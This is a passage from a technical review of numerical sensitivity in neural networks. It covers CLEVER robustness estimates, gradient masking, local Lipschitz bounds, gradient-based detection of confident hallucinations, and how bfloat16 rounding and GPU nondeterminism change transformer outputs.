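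Demmel's explanation also applies to the margin. Let $K = \|\nabla m\|/|m|$, which is the margin's condition number without the factor $\|x\|$. For a linear margin, as the input moves straight towards the tie, $K$ grows at a rate of $K^2$ per unit of distance. This means $1/K$ shrinks at a rate of 1, so it reaches zero after a distance equal to its starting value.

For a curved margin, the rate at which $1/K$ changes can differ from 1 by at most

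$$h = \frac{|m|\,\|H\|}{\|\nabla m\|^2},$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $m$. If $h$ stays well below 1 all the way to the boundary, $1/K$ is a good estimate of the distance. If $h$ is large, the slope at the input may have little to do with the slope at the boundary. A wide margin makes $h$ larger, so the estimate is most trustworthy for inputs that are already close to a tie.

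### CLEVER: looking for the steepest slope nearby

Because the slope can change away from the image, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a score called CLEVER that replaces the slope at the image with the steepest slope in a ball around it. If the margin $m$ never falls faster than $L$ per unit of distance within radius $R$, it can't reach zero within a distance of $\min(m/L, R)$.

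Finding $L$ is difficult. Weng and colleagues drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5, computed the slope at each point and kept the largest from each batch. According to extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, such batch maxima can follow only certain families of distributions. One of these, the reverse Weibull, has a finite upper limit. They fitted it to the 500 maxima and used its upper limit as $L$.

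They compared the score with the lengths of the shortest perturbations that attacks found on eleven networks. For the three ImageNet networks, with a randomly chosen wrong label as the target, the average Euclidean lengths were as follows.

| Network | Attack distance | CLEVER score | Images where the score exceeded the attack distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.595 | 0.466 | 23% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.647 | 0.299 | 2% |
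| MobileNet | 0.603 | 0.439 | 2% |

The averages are the right size, which makes them far better estimates than the product bound. But on nearly a quarter of the Inception-v3 images, the score exceeded the length of a successful attack, which a true lower bound can never do. The score also ranked the three networks in the reverse of the attack's order, although the attack distances were within 9% of each other, so their order matters little. On four CIFAR-10 networks, the two rankings nearly agreed.

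Another weakness of CLEVER's random sampling is that it measures slopes well outside the region that matters and in directions that no attacker would choose. In a space with so many dimensions, almost all of a ball's volume lies next to its surface. Of 512,000 points drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 5 around an ImageNet picture, even the nearest is typically more than 4.99 from the picture, while the successful attacks were about 0.6 from it.

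CLEVER clearly beat an older estimator, SLOPE, which uses slopes between pairs of random points. On a CIFAR-10 convolutional network with random targets, SLOPE estimated a distance of 2.50, but the attack needed only 0.37. Weng and colleagues did not compare CLEVER with confidence or with the margin alone, so it is unclear how much its half a million gradients per image add to these two numbers, which can be read from the network's output.

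### When the gradient misleads

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, gave a simple way to defeat the score. Take a network $g$ that a tiny perturbation can fool, and round each pixel before passing it on:

$$f(x) = g(h(x)), \qquad h(x) = \frac{\lceil cx\rceil}{c}.$$

Here $h$ is a rounding function, a staircase with $c$ steps per unit. With $c = 255$, the picture looks the same and the network works almost as before. But a staircase is flat except at its jumps, so the slope is zero at every randomly sampled point. CLEVER then returns its maximum value, 5, for a network that is still easy to fool. This is an example of *gradient masking*, in which adversarial examples exist but the network's gradients don't help find them.

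CLEVER assumes a function with a finite Lipschitz constant, which a staircase function doesn't have. Goodfellow therefore replaced each jump with a steep ramp and noted that the sampling would miss ramps that were narrow enough. If each ramp takes up a fifth of a step, about a fifth of the pixels sit on ramps with slope 5, so the measured gradient is about $\sqrt5$, or 2.2, times too large and the score is too low. For 512,000 samples of a CIFAR-10 image to miss every ramp, the ramps would have to take up less than a billionth of each step. 32-bit arithmetic usually can't resolve anything that narrow, so the computed function would jump between steps as before.

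Masking can also arise by accident. A sigmoid unit's output levels off for large inputs, and in Goodfellow's example the unit is so far into this flat region that the computer rounds its gradient to zero. The score does not show when this has happened. Goodfellow concluded that an estimate of a bound is not itself a bound.

Weng, Zhang and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They kept the rounding when running the network but treated it as having no effect when computing gradients. With this change, the masking no longer raised the score. On a 121-layer ImageNet network with random targets, the average score was 0.356 without rounding, 0.262 with colours cut to three bits per channel, and 0.278 with the images compressed as JPEGs.

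This answers the staircase example, but only because the designer knows which operation hides the slope. Accidental masking is harder to deal with. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and cites work showing that one-step adversarial training can produce a network for which linear approximations of the loss are unreliable. Singh and colleagues' network, whose accuracy seemed to improve under a larger one-step attack, may be an example. Luo and colleagues still include CLEVER among the estimation methods in their 2026 review.

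### How far a derivative can be trusted

*On Extensions of CLEVER* also gives a distance that accounts for curvature. Let $b$ be the slope at the image, and let $a$ be the largest spectral norm of the second-derivative matrix anywhere in the ball. The margin after a step of length $r$ is at least $m - br - \tfrac12 ar^2$, so the label can't change while that expression stays positive. Solving for $r$ and writing $h = am/b^2$ gives

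$$r = \frac{m}{b}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{1+2h}-1}{h},$$

or $R$ if that is smaller. The first factor is the first-order estimate and the second is the correction. The correction is 0.95 when $h = 0.1$ and 0.73 when $h = 1$, but only a third when $h = 12$. In the earlier example with margin $1 - x^2$, $h$ is 1.5 and the correction is 2/3, which turns the first-order estimate of 0.75 into the true distance, 0.5.

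Weng and colleagues again had to estimate $a$ by sampling. On a small CIFAR-10 network with smooth activation functions, the curvature version gave the longer distance for 82% of images when the target was the runner-up class, but for only 24% when the target was random. That makes sense, because random targets are further away and the curvature penalty grows with the square of the distance. The distances from both versions were still far too short, between a seventh and a quarter of the average attack distance for these targets.

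For a ReLU network, the second derivatives are zero wherever they exist, so you can't detect curvature from the derivatives at one point. The slope changes only when a unit switches on or off, so a useful check has to cover a whole region. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) gives such a check without sampling. It uses the semidefinite approach described earlier, which allows every ReLU slope to be anything from 0 to 1. In a small ball, however, many units can't switch, and fixing their slopes tightens the bound. The algorithm goes through the layers in order, bounding each unit's input and then using that range to narrow the unit's slope. The computation grows linearly with depth.

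In a random five-layer network with leaky ReLU units, which have a small positive slope for negative inputs, the Jacobian norm at the chosen input was 0.235. The guaranteed upper bound on the slope was also 0.235 within a ball of radius 1/625, so the derivative describes every step in that ball. The bound rose to 0.95 at radius 1/25 and 9.2 at radius 1. The network may be less steep than these bounds, but at radius 1 the derivative at the centre no longer rules out a slope 39 times as large. Replacing a token in a prompt is also a finite step, often a long one, so the slope at the original embedding may not hold all the way to the new one.

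### Ranking networks

The largest early test, by Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, concerned ordinary accuracy rather than attacks. They trained more than 335,000 fully connected networks with varied widths, depths and training methods. For the main comparison on CIFAR-10, they kept 2,160 that labelled every training image correctly. For each network, they calculated the size of the Jacobian of the softmax probabilities, defined as the square root of the sum of its squared entries, and averaged it over the test images. This measures the average response to random noise, not the worst case.

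Networks with lower average local sensitivity generalised better on every data set tested. The relation also held between pairs of networks that differed in a single choice, such as whether the training labels were correct or random. Counting how often ReLU units switched along a path predicted generalisation less well, because larger networks have more units to switch.

Much of this may just reflect the network's confidence. If the logits have similar slopes everywhere, the correct class's row in the Jacobian of the output probabilities has a length roughly proportional to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of that class. This factor comes from the softmax and is as small at $p = 0.01$, when the network is confidently wrong, as at $p = 0.99$. Novak and colleagues derived this relation, and their results fit it. The images with the largest Jacobians were mostly mislabelled, but some mislabelled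 images had Jacobians many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly labelled ones. The Jacobian of the logits, which lacks the confidence factor, predicted test performance less well. Novak and colleagues did not test confidence as a baseline.

They also found that networks are flatter near their training data. Along a closed path through three MNIST training digits, the Jacobian shrank near each digit and grew in between. This can make the first-order distance unreliable, since the slope at a training image may be gentler than the slopes farther from it.

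Xu and Sivaranjani tested their local constants against attacks. They trained two MNIST networks, each with three hidden layers of 128 units, and trained one of them with a penalty on the Jacobian. Both labelled at least 98% of test images correctly. They then used a 40-step gradient attack to search for errors within a given distance of each test image. The constants below are averages over 20 images.

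| Radius | Local constant, standard | Local constant, penalised | Failures, standard | Failures, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 78.7 | 60.0 | 9.65% | 4.25% |
| 1/16 | 71.7 | 55.5 | 2.48% | 1.97% |
| 1/64 | 41.3 | 35.9 | 2.04% | 1.90% |
| 1/256 | 17.5 | 7.4 | 1.95% | 1.87% |

The penalised network had the smaller constant and fewer failures at every radius. But with only two networks, a measure unrelated to robustness would give the right order half the time. The differences in the constants also don't match the differences in failure rates well. The constants differ most, by a factor of 2.4, at the smallest radius, where the failure rates are almost equal and most failures are probably ordinary errors.

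The constants are almost no help in identifying which images are fragile. At radius 1/2, all 20 images had the same constant to at least six digits, but the guaranteed radii computed from it on the penalised network ranged from 0.00017 to 0.017, a factor of about 100, entirely because the images' margins differed. Even at radius 1/256, the constants varied by less than a factor of two, so ranking these images by margin alone would give almost the same order as the full calculation. The guaranteed radii were also very conservative. Using the analysed radius that gave the best guarantee for each image, they averaged 0.012, about six times the radius from the product bound, yet the attack left more than 95% of the penalised network's labels correct at a distance of 0.5.

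### Confident factual errors in language models

Language models sometimes make the same false claim with high confidence every time. Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed (2026), in *From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations*, call these errors *stubborn hallucinations* and try to detect them with gradients. They hypothesise that a well-supported fact survives small changes to the weights, while a memorised error depends on precise weight values.

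Their method, EPGS, treats the model's answer as if it were correct and picks out the name in it, such as a film director's. It computes the gradient of the loss on that name with respect to the weights of the last transformer block. It then adds random noise to the question's embeddings and computes the gradient again. The score is

$$S = \|g_{\text{clean}}\|\,\big(1 - \cos(g_{\text{clean}}, g_{\text{noisy}})\big),$$

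so it is high when the first gradient is long and the noise changes its direction.

Liew and colleagues isolated confident errors by sampling five answers per question and keeping only the questions where the answers agreed. The table gives the probability that a random wrong answer scores higher than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Length-normalised entropy, computed from the model's token probabilities, is the baseline closest to plain confidence. Other baselines include asking the model whether its answer is false and measuring how much the samples disagree in meaning.

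| Model | Questions | Length-normalised entropy | Best other baseline | EPGS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | TriviaQA | 0.611 | 0.687 | 0.698 |
| Llama-2-7B | SQuAD | 0.622 | 0.600 | 0.737 |
| Llama-2-7B | Natural Questions | 0.610 | 0.675 | 0.702 |
| Llama-3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.582 | 0.695 | 0.719 |
| Llama-3-8B | SQuAD | 0.664 | 0.609 | 0.782 |
| Llama-3-8B | Natural Questions | 0.536 | 0.761 | 0.766 |

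EPGS was best in all six cases, though by very little in some. On complete question sets with three models, it was best in all 12 comparisons when answers were graded by similarity of meaning, and in 6 of 12 when they were graded by word overlap with the reference answer. It beat length-normalised entropy in all 24 comparisons.

That is the best evidence here that a gradient can rank inputs better than a confidence measure, but the comparison isn't quite fair because EPGS uses only the name, while the entropy baseline covers the whole answer, including words like "was directed by". Without the restriction to names, EPGS on Llama-2-7B fell from 0.695 to 0.613 on Natural Questions, below the entropy baseline's 0.672. On Llama-3-8B, EPGS kept most of its lead.

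The score also depends directly on the model's confidence. The gradient of the loss with respect to the logits has a length between $1-p$ and $\sqrt2\,(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of the token in question. The gradient with respect to the weights also scales with $1-p$, so, other things being equal, $\|g_{\text{clean}}\|$ is twenty times as long at $p = 0.8$ as at $p = 0.99$. The natural test would be to compare EPGS with the probability of the name alone, but the baselines did not include that probability.

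The same doubt applies to the evidence for the hypothesis about weights. Liew and colleagues measured the largest curvature of the loss with respect to the weights for 50 facts and 50 stubborn errors, all with probabilities above 80%, and found that it was 2.5 times as large on average for the errors. But curvature contains a factor of roughly $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is that probability, so confidence of 95% in the facts and 86% in the errors would be enough to produce that ratio.

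The default version of EPGS is also not a local measurement. Its noise was 8 to 47 times as long as the embeddings, depending on the model, so it mostly obscured the question. Noise a hundred times smaller did better in all six settings tested, which is encouraging for the idea of local sensitivity. But replacing the noise with the added prompt "Please answer this:" gave the same six results to four decimal places. Either the table contains a mistake or the kind of perturbation hardly matters, in which case the length of the first gradient may explain most of the method's performance.

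The method needs access to the model's weights and works best on questions whose answer is a name. Liew and colleagues also expect it to flag some rare but true facts, because a model may have memorised those in the same brittle way as its errors.

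## Rounding errors and their growth through layers

Computers round almost every number they compute, so every run of a network contains small errors that have nothing to do with the question it was given. If these errors change the network's answer, the network is brittle in the most basic sense.

The size of the rounding errors depends on the number format. Language models commonly run in *bfloat16*, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits and a unit roundoff of $2^{-8}$, about 0.4%. *Float16* also takes 16 bits but has eleven significant digits, so its unit roundoff is about 0.05%. *Float32*, a 32-bit format, has 24 significant digits and a unit roundoff of $2^{-24}$, about $6 \times 10^{-8}$.

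Even a small amplification factor compounds over many layers. If a relative error grows by a factor of 1.1 per layer, 80 layers multiply it by $1.1^{80}$, or about 2,000. A float32 rounding error from the first layer would be about 0.01% of the result at the end, but a bfloat16 error would be eight times as large as the result itself. Language models of this depth work in bfloat16, so typical relative errors must grow more slowly.

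When a computer rounds after each addition, the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, where the next number above 1 is 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is just enough to round the total up to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1, and adding 0.0027 to that gives 1 again. Graphics chips (GPUs) split long sums into pieces, and the split can depend on the type of chip, the number of chips and the *batch size*, which is how many requests they process together. The same prompt can therefore get different rounding errors from one run to the next.

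### Rounding as a small change to the weights

Zielinski and Hsu showed that a sequence of two backward stable programs may not itself be backward stable. *Deterministic and probabilistic backward error analysis of neural networks in floating-point arithmetic* (Beuzeville, Buttari and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by treating the weights as data. Each layer's rounding error then becomes a small change to that layer's weights, and the computed output is the exact output of a slightly different network.

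To see how large the change is, take a layer that multiplies a vector of $n$ entries by a matrix and applies an activation function $\phi$. Each product in the sum picks up at most $n$ factors of the form $1+\delta$ with $|\delta| \le u$, so its weight changes by a relative amount of at most about $nu$. The activation function adds an error of at most $\ell u$ to its output, where $\ell$ is a small constant (2 for tanh in their tests). Moving that error back to the function's input divides it by the function's condition number $\kappa_\phi$. To first order, the relative change to any weight is therefore at most

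$$\Big(n + \frac{\ell}{\kappa_\phi}\Big)u.$$

The second term can be very large when the error is harmless. At an input of 5, tanh is nearly flat and its condition number is about 0.0009, so $\ell/\kappa_\phi$ is about 2,200. But rounding error in evaluating the activation function changes the output by at most $2u$. The backward error is large only because the input would have to change a lot to produce that small change in the output.

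The worst case also assumes that all $n$ errors have the same sign. If they have mean zero and earlier errors don't predict later ones, they partly cancel, and $n$ can be replaced by $\lambda\sqrt n$. For one sum, this bound holds with probability at least $1 - 2e^{-\lambda^2/2}$. With 784 inputs, the bound falls from $784u$ to $28\lambda u$. Beuzeville and colleagues set $\lambda = 1$ in their tests, which gives no guarantee because $1 - 2e^{-1/2}$ is negative. Their fully connected test network had about 900,000 weights, and $\lambda$ must be about 6.2 for 99% confidence that the bound holds for all of them.

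For the forward error, they use a componentwise condition number that covers all the data at once. If $J$ contains the derivatives of the outputs $y$ with respect to both the input and the weights, and the vector $a$ lists the input and the weights, then

$$\kappa = \big\|\,\mathrm{diag}(y)^{-1}\,J\,\mathrm{diag}(a)\,\big\|_\infty .$$

Here the norm is the largest sum of absolute values in any row.

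Beuzeville and colleagues tested the bounds on FashionMNIST, a dataset of small clothing images. They trained a fully connected network and a convolutional one to about 90% accuracy, ran both in float32, and treated the double-precision results as exact. The bounds held but were pessimistic, even the one with $\sqrt n$. A bound of about $2.5u$, which doesn't depend on the width, was much closer to the measured error. It comes from an earlier result by Higham and Mary for random data centred on zero, which trained weights resemble.

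The convolutional network had about a tenth of the other network's backward error but a similar forward error, so its condition number was about ten times as large. Beuzeville and colleagues suggest that convolutional layers make networks more sensitive. This is only a guess, because they compared just one network of each kind, and the convolutional network also had six layers with weights while the other had four.

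Their experiments with random networks show why it helps to consider the condition number and the backward error separately. With weights centred on zero, adding layers raised the forward error while the backward error fell slightly, so the increase came from the condition number. With positive weights, adding layers pushed tanh into its flat region, where the backward error grew and the forward error shrank.

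### Rounding errors are not adversarial

A condition number measures how much an error is amplified in the worst direction, and there is no reason to expect rounding errors to point that way. Maheshwari, Malaya and colleagues (2023), in *An Estimator for the Sensitivity to Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, measured the difference between adversarial and random perturbations on AlexNet and VGG-19, two older image classifiers. They found a small adversarial perturbation for each of 16,500 ImageNet pictures, then replaced it with a random one of the same length. The table gives the relative change in the logits divided by the relative change in the picture.

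| Network | Adversarial, smallest | Adversarial, average | Adversarial, largest | Random, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 12 | 102 | 651 | Under 2 |
| VGG-19 | 16 | 117 | 825 | About 3 |

They then estimated how many bits of precision a picture needs as $\lceil\log_2 \kappa\rceil + 1$, where $\kappa$ is the amplification. This gives 11 bits for the largest values in the table and 8 for the averages. For the random perturbations, the formula would give only 2 or 3 bits, so choosing a format for the adversarial case is a very cautious way to guard against rounding errors.

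A few pictures needed almost no perturbation. The smallest successful perturbation for AlexNet was about $10^{-8}$ of the picture's length, less than the unit roundoff of float32. These pictures must have been near-ties between classes before they were perturbed.

### Exponential bounds for transformers

For language models, the worst-case theory is much more alarming. Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical Error Analysis of Large Language Models*, bound the relative error of each output entry of a transformer, and the bound grows exponentially with the number of layers. The main cause is attention. Up to a constant, an attention layer scores the tokens $x_i$ and $x_t$ as

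$$x_i^{\mathsf T}\,W_k^{\mathsf T}W_q\,x_t,$$

where $W_k$ and $W_q$ are learned matrices called the *key* and *query* matrices. If all $L$ layers are identical and $d$ is the length of a token vector, the error bound grows like

$$\Big(1 + 4\sqrt d\;\sigma_{\max}\big(|W_k|^{\mathsf T}|W_q|\big)\;\kappa\big(W_k^{\mathsf T}W_q\big)\Big)^{L}.$$

The bound is therefore larger when the key-query product is large or ill conditioned. But even if both matrices are the identity, the bound grows by a factor of 257 per layer when $d = 4096$, or about $10^{77}$ over 32 layers. Budzinskiy and colleagues say that they greatly overestimate the base, so the formula is mainly useful for finding the parts of a transformer that can amplify errors.

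One such part is layer normalisation, which subtracts the average of a vector's entries from each entry. Any entry close to the average loses most of its accuracy, just as $x - 1$ does at $x = 1.001$. A newer version, RMS normalisation, avoids this problem by skipping the subtraction.

Budzinskiy and colleagues also simulated transformers of 40 identical layers, with 20 numbers per token, using 5,000 sets of random weights. The mean error grew almost exponentially with depth, but the median was orders of magnitude lower, so a few runs with very large errors accounted for most of the mean. For example, if 999 runs have an error of 0.0001 and one has an error of 10, the mean is about 0.01, a hundred times the median. When they multiplied the key-query product by $\lambda$, the error grew roughly in proportion to $\lambda$ with 10 layers and to $\lambda^2$ with 20, much more slowly than the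 bound, which grows like $\lambda^L$ for large $\lambda$.

Real transformers seem to behave more like the median. *TTrace* (2025), a method for finding bugs in training programs, needs an estimate of how much error is normal. In measurements on transformers with up to 128 layers (the largest Llama 3 model has 126), relative errors stayed within a small constant times the precision of the number format.

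The word "relative" is important because a transformer's internal state also grows. *Cognitive Activation and Chaotic Dynamics in Large Language Models* (Li, Leng and colleagues, 2025) found that the state's length in a 40-layer Qwen model grows by a factor of about 1.32 per layer in the first ten layers and about 1.08 per layer after that. The state grows roughly a hundredfold over the whole network, so an absolute error that also grew a hundredfold would stay about the same size relative to the state. Li and colleagues treat language models as chaotic systems, but the state's growth is not evidence of chaos, because a Lyapunov exponent measures how fast two nearby states separate.

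A bound that is far too large can still rank inputs correctly. Baek (2025), in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, tested this with the estimate

$$\text{relative error} \;\lesssim\; \frac{u}{\|X_L\|}\,\big(g_1 M_1 + g_2 M_2 + \dots + g_L M_L\big).$$

Here $M_\ell$ estimates the new error from layer $\ell$, $X_L$ is the final state, and $g_\ell$ is the most that the later layers can amplify that error. Each layer adds an update to the state it receives, so it amplifies an earlier error by at most $1+\rho$, where $\rho$ is the Jacobian norm of the update. $g_\ell$ is the product of these factors over all layers after $\ell$. Baek used approximations of these quantities that take little compute on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, and compared the prediction with the actual difference between 16-bit and float32 runs on passages of text.

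The average correlation was 0.37, and it was positive in all 18 runs. Without the factors for later layers it fell to 0.21, so the amplification terms add information. Still, a correlation of 0.37 accounts for only about 14% of the variation. To find which layers caused the error, Baek also switched one layer at a time to float32. The estimate correctly identified the more harmful of two layers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

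### Why layers stretch more than the whole network

The product bound is too large when the direction stretched most differs from layer to layer. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) measured this misalignment during training, using saved copies of two small language models, Pythia-70M with 6 layers and Pythia-160M with 12. For each layer, Farid divided the largest factor by which it can stretch a perturbation by the growth of the state, then took the logarithm to get a one-step Lyapunov exponent. A second exponent measures the largest stretching by the whole network, averaged per layer, without correcting for the state's growth.

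| | 70M, before training | 70M, after | 160M, before training | 160M, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average exponent of a single layer, relative to the state | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.59 | 2.17 |
| Exponent of the whole network, per layer | 0.87 | About 1.1 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| Alignment | 0.67 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

*Alignment* is the logarithm of the whole network's stretching, divided by the sum of the logarithms of the individual layers' stretching. It would be 1 if every layer mapped its most stretched direction onto the next layer's most stretched direction.

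Training made the individual layers much more sensitive, but the sensitivity of the whole network changed far less because alignment fell. In the trained 160M model, the whole network's largest stretching factor is $e^{12 \times 0.58}$, or about 1,000, while the product of the individual layers' factors is more than $10^{13}$. Khromov and Singh found the same kind of excess in image classifiers.

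Even the factor of 1,000 overstates the problem for rounding. The three rows of the table imply that the state itself grew by a factor of a few hundred, so the worst *relative* amplification was probably ten or less. This estimate is rough because it uses rounded averages, but it agrees with the small relative errors that *TTrace* reports. Farid used only eight prompts of 16 tokens each and did not test whether alignment predicts robustness.

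### Steep slopes from tiny steps

A recent paper seems to show the opposite. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, report slopes near a million in Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, even in float32. They moved the embeddings of a prompt by a distance $\epsilon$ in a chosen direction $v$ and measured

$$D(\epsilon, v) = \frac{\|f(x+\epsilon v) - f(x)\|}{\epsilon},$$

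where $f$ is the model's final internal state, just before the logits. They describe three regimes:

- In the *constant* regime, the step is so small that rounding removes it, and the output is identical to the last bit.
- In the *chaotic* regime, rounding errors dominate, and the measured slope hardly depends on the direction.
- In the *signal-dominated* regime, with steps of about 0.1, the directions that the Jacobian stretches most do produce the largest changes.

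Dividing by $\epsilon$ explains most of this pattern. Suppose that rounding adds a small error of size $r$ to the output, and that the error changes erratically whenever the input changes enough to register. The measured slope is then at most about

$$\|Jv\| + \frac{r}{\epsilon}.$$

If $r$ is 0.0001 and the step $\epsilon$ is $10^{-10}$, the second term is a million, whatever the Jacobian is. With a step of 0.1, it is 0.001. Rounding makes the computed function a staircase, like the one Goodfellow used to criticize CLEVER, so the slope measured across a jump depends mainly on the step size.

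Islam and colleagues' main table fits this explanation. They increased the perturbation in very small steps and computed the slope between each pair of neighbouring points. *AdvBench* is a set of harmful requests, and *TruthfulQA* is a set of factual questions.

| Model | Prompts | Median slope | Mean slope | Largest change in the final state | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 0 | 3.8 million | 0.0001 | 0.62 |
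| Llama-3.1-8B | TruthfulQA | 0 | 8.8 million | 0.015 | 0.54 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | AdvBench | 0 | 0.7 million | 0.0003 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | TruthfulQA | 0 | 0.3 million | 0.0003 | 0.98 |

Most steps changed nothing, so the median slope is zero, and a few jumps produced the very large means. The state never moved far, and the margin between the top two tokens barely changed. The largest average drop in that margin was from 0.535 to 0.504, for Llama on TruthfulQA. The final state moved no further on harmful requests than on factual questions.

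The paper's most striking pictures show the choice of next token switching back and forth between two options. Islam and colleagues produced them by adjusting the embeddings of "The capital of France is" until the top two logits were almost equal, then trying a grid of perturbations no larger than $10^{-8}$ in each direction. Around 16% of neighbouring grid points gave different tokens, and one plane contained 861 separate regions. The pictures show what happens when the margin is smaller than the rounding error, but not how often that happens with real prompts.

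Islam and colleagues also searched for the largest step that leaves the output completely unchanged. It was about $10^{-10}$ in every direction, although the Jacobian's stretching factors ranged from 615 down to almost zero. They say this contradicts classical conditioning theory, but a condition number describes the exact function, while this experiment measures how large a step must be to change the program's rounded output. The program's backward error is much larger than $10^{-10}$, so it hides the effect of such a small step.

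Their proposed remedy supports this reading. A single measurement in the most sensitive direction gave a slope above 900, but the exact value was 615. When they added tiny random noise to the embeddings and averaged the outputs of 100 runs, the estimate settled near 600. Averaging removes rounding noise, leaving an ordinary, finite slope. They also suggest that numerical chaos explains failures in systems of several cooperating models, but did not run any such system.

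### When rounding changes the answer

Near-ties occur in ordinary use. Yuan and colleagues ran four language models on the same problems with 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. The models always picked the most probable token, so in exact arithmetic each model's 12 runs would have been identical.

For a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1, the standard deviation of accuracy on AIME 2024 across the 12 settings was 9.2 percentage points in bfloat16, 5.7 in float16 and zero in float32. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so 9.2 points is about three problems. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the standard deviation in bfloat16 was 1.0 point, even though more than 90% of the answers differed somewhere in their wording, compared with 2.2% in float32.

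In one of their examples, two runs ranked the two leading candidates for the next word differently. The first run gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. The first pair of probabilities corresponds to a logit gap of 0.125, which is exactly the spacing of bfloat16 numbers between 16 and 32. If the logits were in that range, a single rounding step in one of them could account for the difference between the runs. Once the runs picked different words, the rest of the text could diverge too.

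Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, traced rounding errors through five language models. They gave every run the same tokens, so that differences in the text could not add to the error, and compared the internal states with those of a float32 run. In Qwen3-14B, the mean squared error grew exponentially with depth, and some layers contributed much more than others. Mean squared error is an absolute measure, so part of this growth may only reflect internal states that get larger with depth.

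They also traced the error to the rounding of results between operations. The small programs that run each operation on a chip, called *kernels*, mostly calculate in float32 even when the model is nominally in bfloat16, but they round their results to 16 bits before passing them on. This makes the width $n$ in the earlier bounds much less important. For a sum of 4,096 terms, the worst-case float32 error is about 0.02%, while the final rounding to bfloat16 can add 0.4%.

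On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Zhu and colleagues describe a threshold in mean squared error below which rounding errors hardly ever change the chosen answer and above which the share of changed answers rises steeply. Even 1% of bfloat16's mean squared error was above the threshold. They then measured how often answers changed on 4,500 problems from medicine, law and finance. The table gives the results for Qwen3-14B, where the typical error is the square root of the mean squared error. *TF32* is a format with float16's precision that speeds up multiplication, and *HEAL* is their method.

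| Arithmetic | Typical error in the final state | Answers that differ from float32 reference | Time per token on an H100 chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 0.036 | 8.03% | 42 ms |
| float16 | 0.0051 | 3.84% | Not reported |
| TF32 | 0.0035 | 2.11% | 115 ms |
| HEAL | 0.00011 | 0.07% | 92 ms |
| float32 | 0.000013 | 0.01% | 547 ms |

In these figures, the share of changed answers seems to rise gradually with the error rather than jump at a threshold. From HEAL to TF32, the typical error and the share of changed answers both grow about thirtyfold. We would expect this if small margins are spread evenly. An answer can change only if a margin is smaller than the error in the logits, and the share of evenly spread margins below a small value is proportional to that value. With bfloat16, the share of changed answers is well below what proportional growth would give, presumably because larger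 margins are not spread so evenly.

Zhu and colleagues found that HEAL did not consistently raise or lower accuracy, so rounding seems to turn wrong answers into right ones about as often as the reverse. It still matters to a patient or a client that the advice can depend on which chip processed the question.

More precision fixes nearly all of this, but float32 took 13 times as long per token as bfloat16 on the H100. Yuan and colleagues proposed a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to float32 just before each multiplication. It uses 34% less memory than full float32 but does not solve the speed problem, because Zhu and colleagues' float32 timings already include it. HEAL instead splits a number into two 16-bit parts, multiplies each part separately and adds the results. This keeps the work on the chip's fast 16-bit units and takes about 2.2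 times as long as bfloat16.

Another remedy is to fix the order of the additions. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), He and Thinking Machines Lab built bfloat16 kernels whose results don't depend on the batch size, but whose matrix multiplications are about 20% slower. These kernels give repeatable results on one type of chip but not across types. The paper's own system, ReproFuse, gives repeatable results across chip types by using only one standardised arithmetic operation. Fixing the order makes the rounding errors repeatable but doesn't shrink them or widen the margins, so a near-tie stays just as sensitive to any other small change.

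## Error growth over generated text and chains of steps

Each token that a language model generates becomes part of its next input, so an error at one step can affect every later step. The condition number of a single step no longer settles how sensitive the result is. To first order, a perturbation $\Delta x_0$ of the starting state becomes

$$\Delta x_t \approx J_t\,J_{t-1}\cdots J_1\,\Delta x_0$$

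after $t$ steps, where $J_i$ is the Jacobian of step $i$. The layers of a network give the same kind of product, but a network has at most a hundred or so layers, while a text can have many thousands of tokens.

Each step also adds an error of its own, for example by rounding. Suppose that every step multiplies the existing error by the same amplification factor $a$ and then adds a new error $\delta$. Starting from zero,

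$$e_{t+1} = a\,e_t + \delta, \qquad e_t = \delta\,\frac{a^t-1}{a-1}.$$

With $a = 0.9$, the error levels off at $10\delta$, where each step removes as much error as it adds. With $a = 1.1$, it reaches about $1160\delta$ after 50 steps and about $138{,}000\delta$ after 100. Halving $\delta$ halves the error in both cases, so if $a$ is above 1, greater precision at each step only delays large errors.

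People often use a different model for chains of steps that are simply right or wrong. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, and one failure ruins the result, 100 steps succeed with probability $0.99^{100}$, or 37%. This model allows no recovery. To add it, let $f$ be the probability that a correct chain goes wrong at a given step, and $r$ the probability that a chain that has gone wrong gets back on track. The probability $b_t$ of being off track then follows

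$$b_{t+1} = (1-f-r)\,b_t + f,$$

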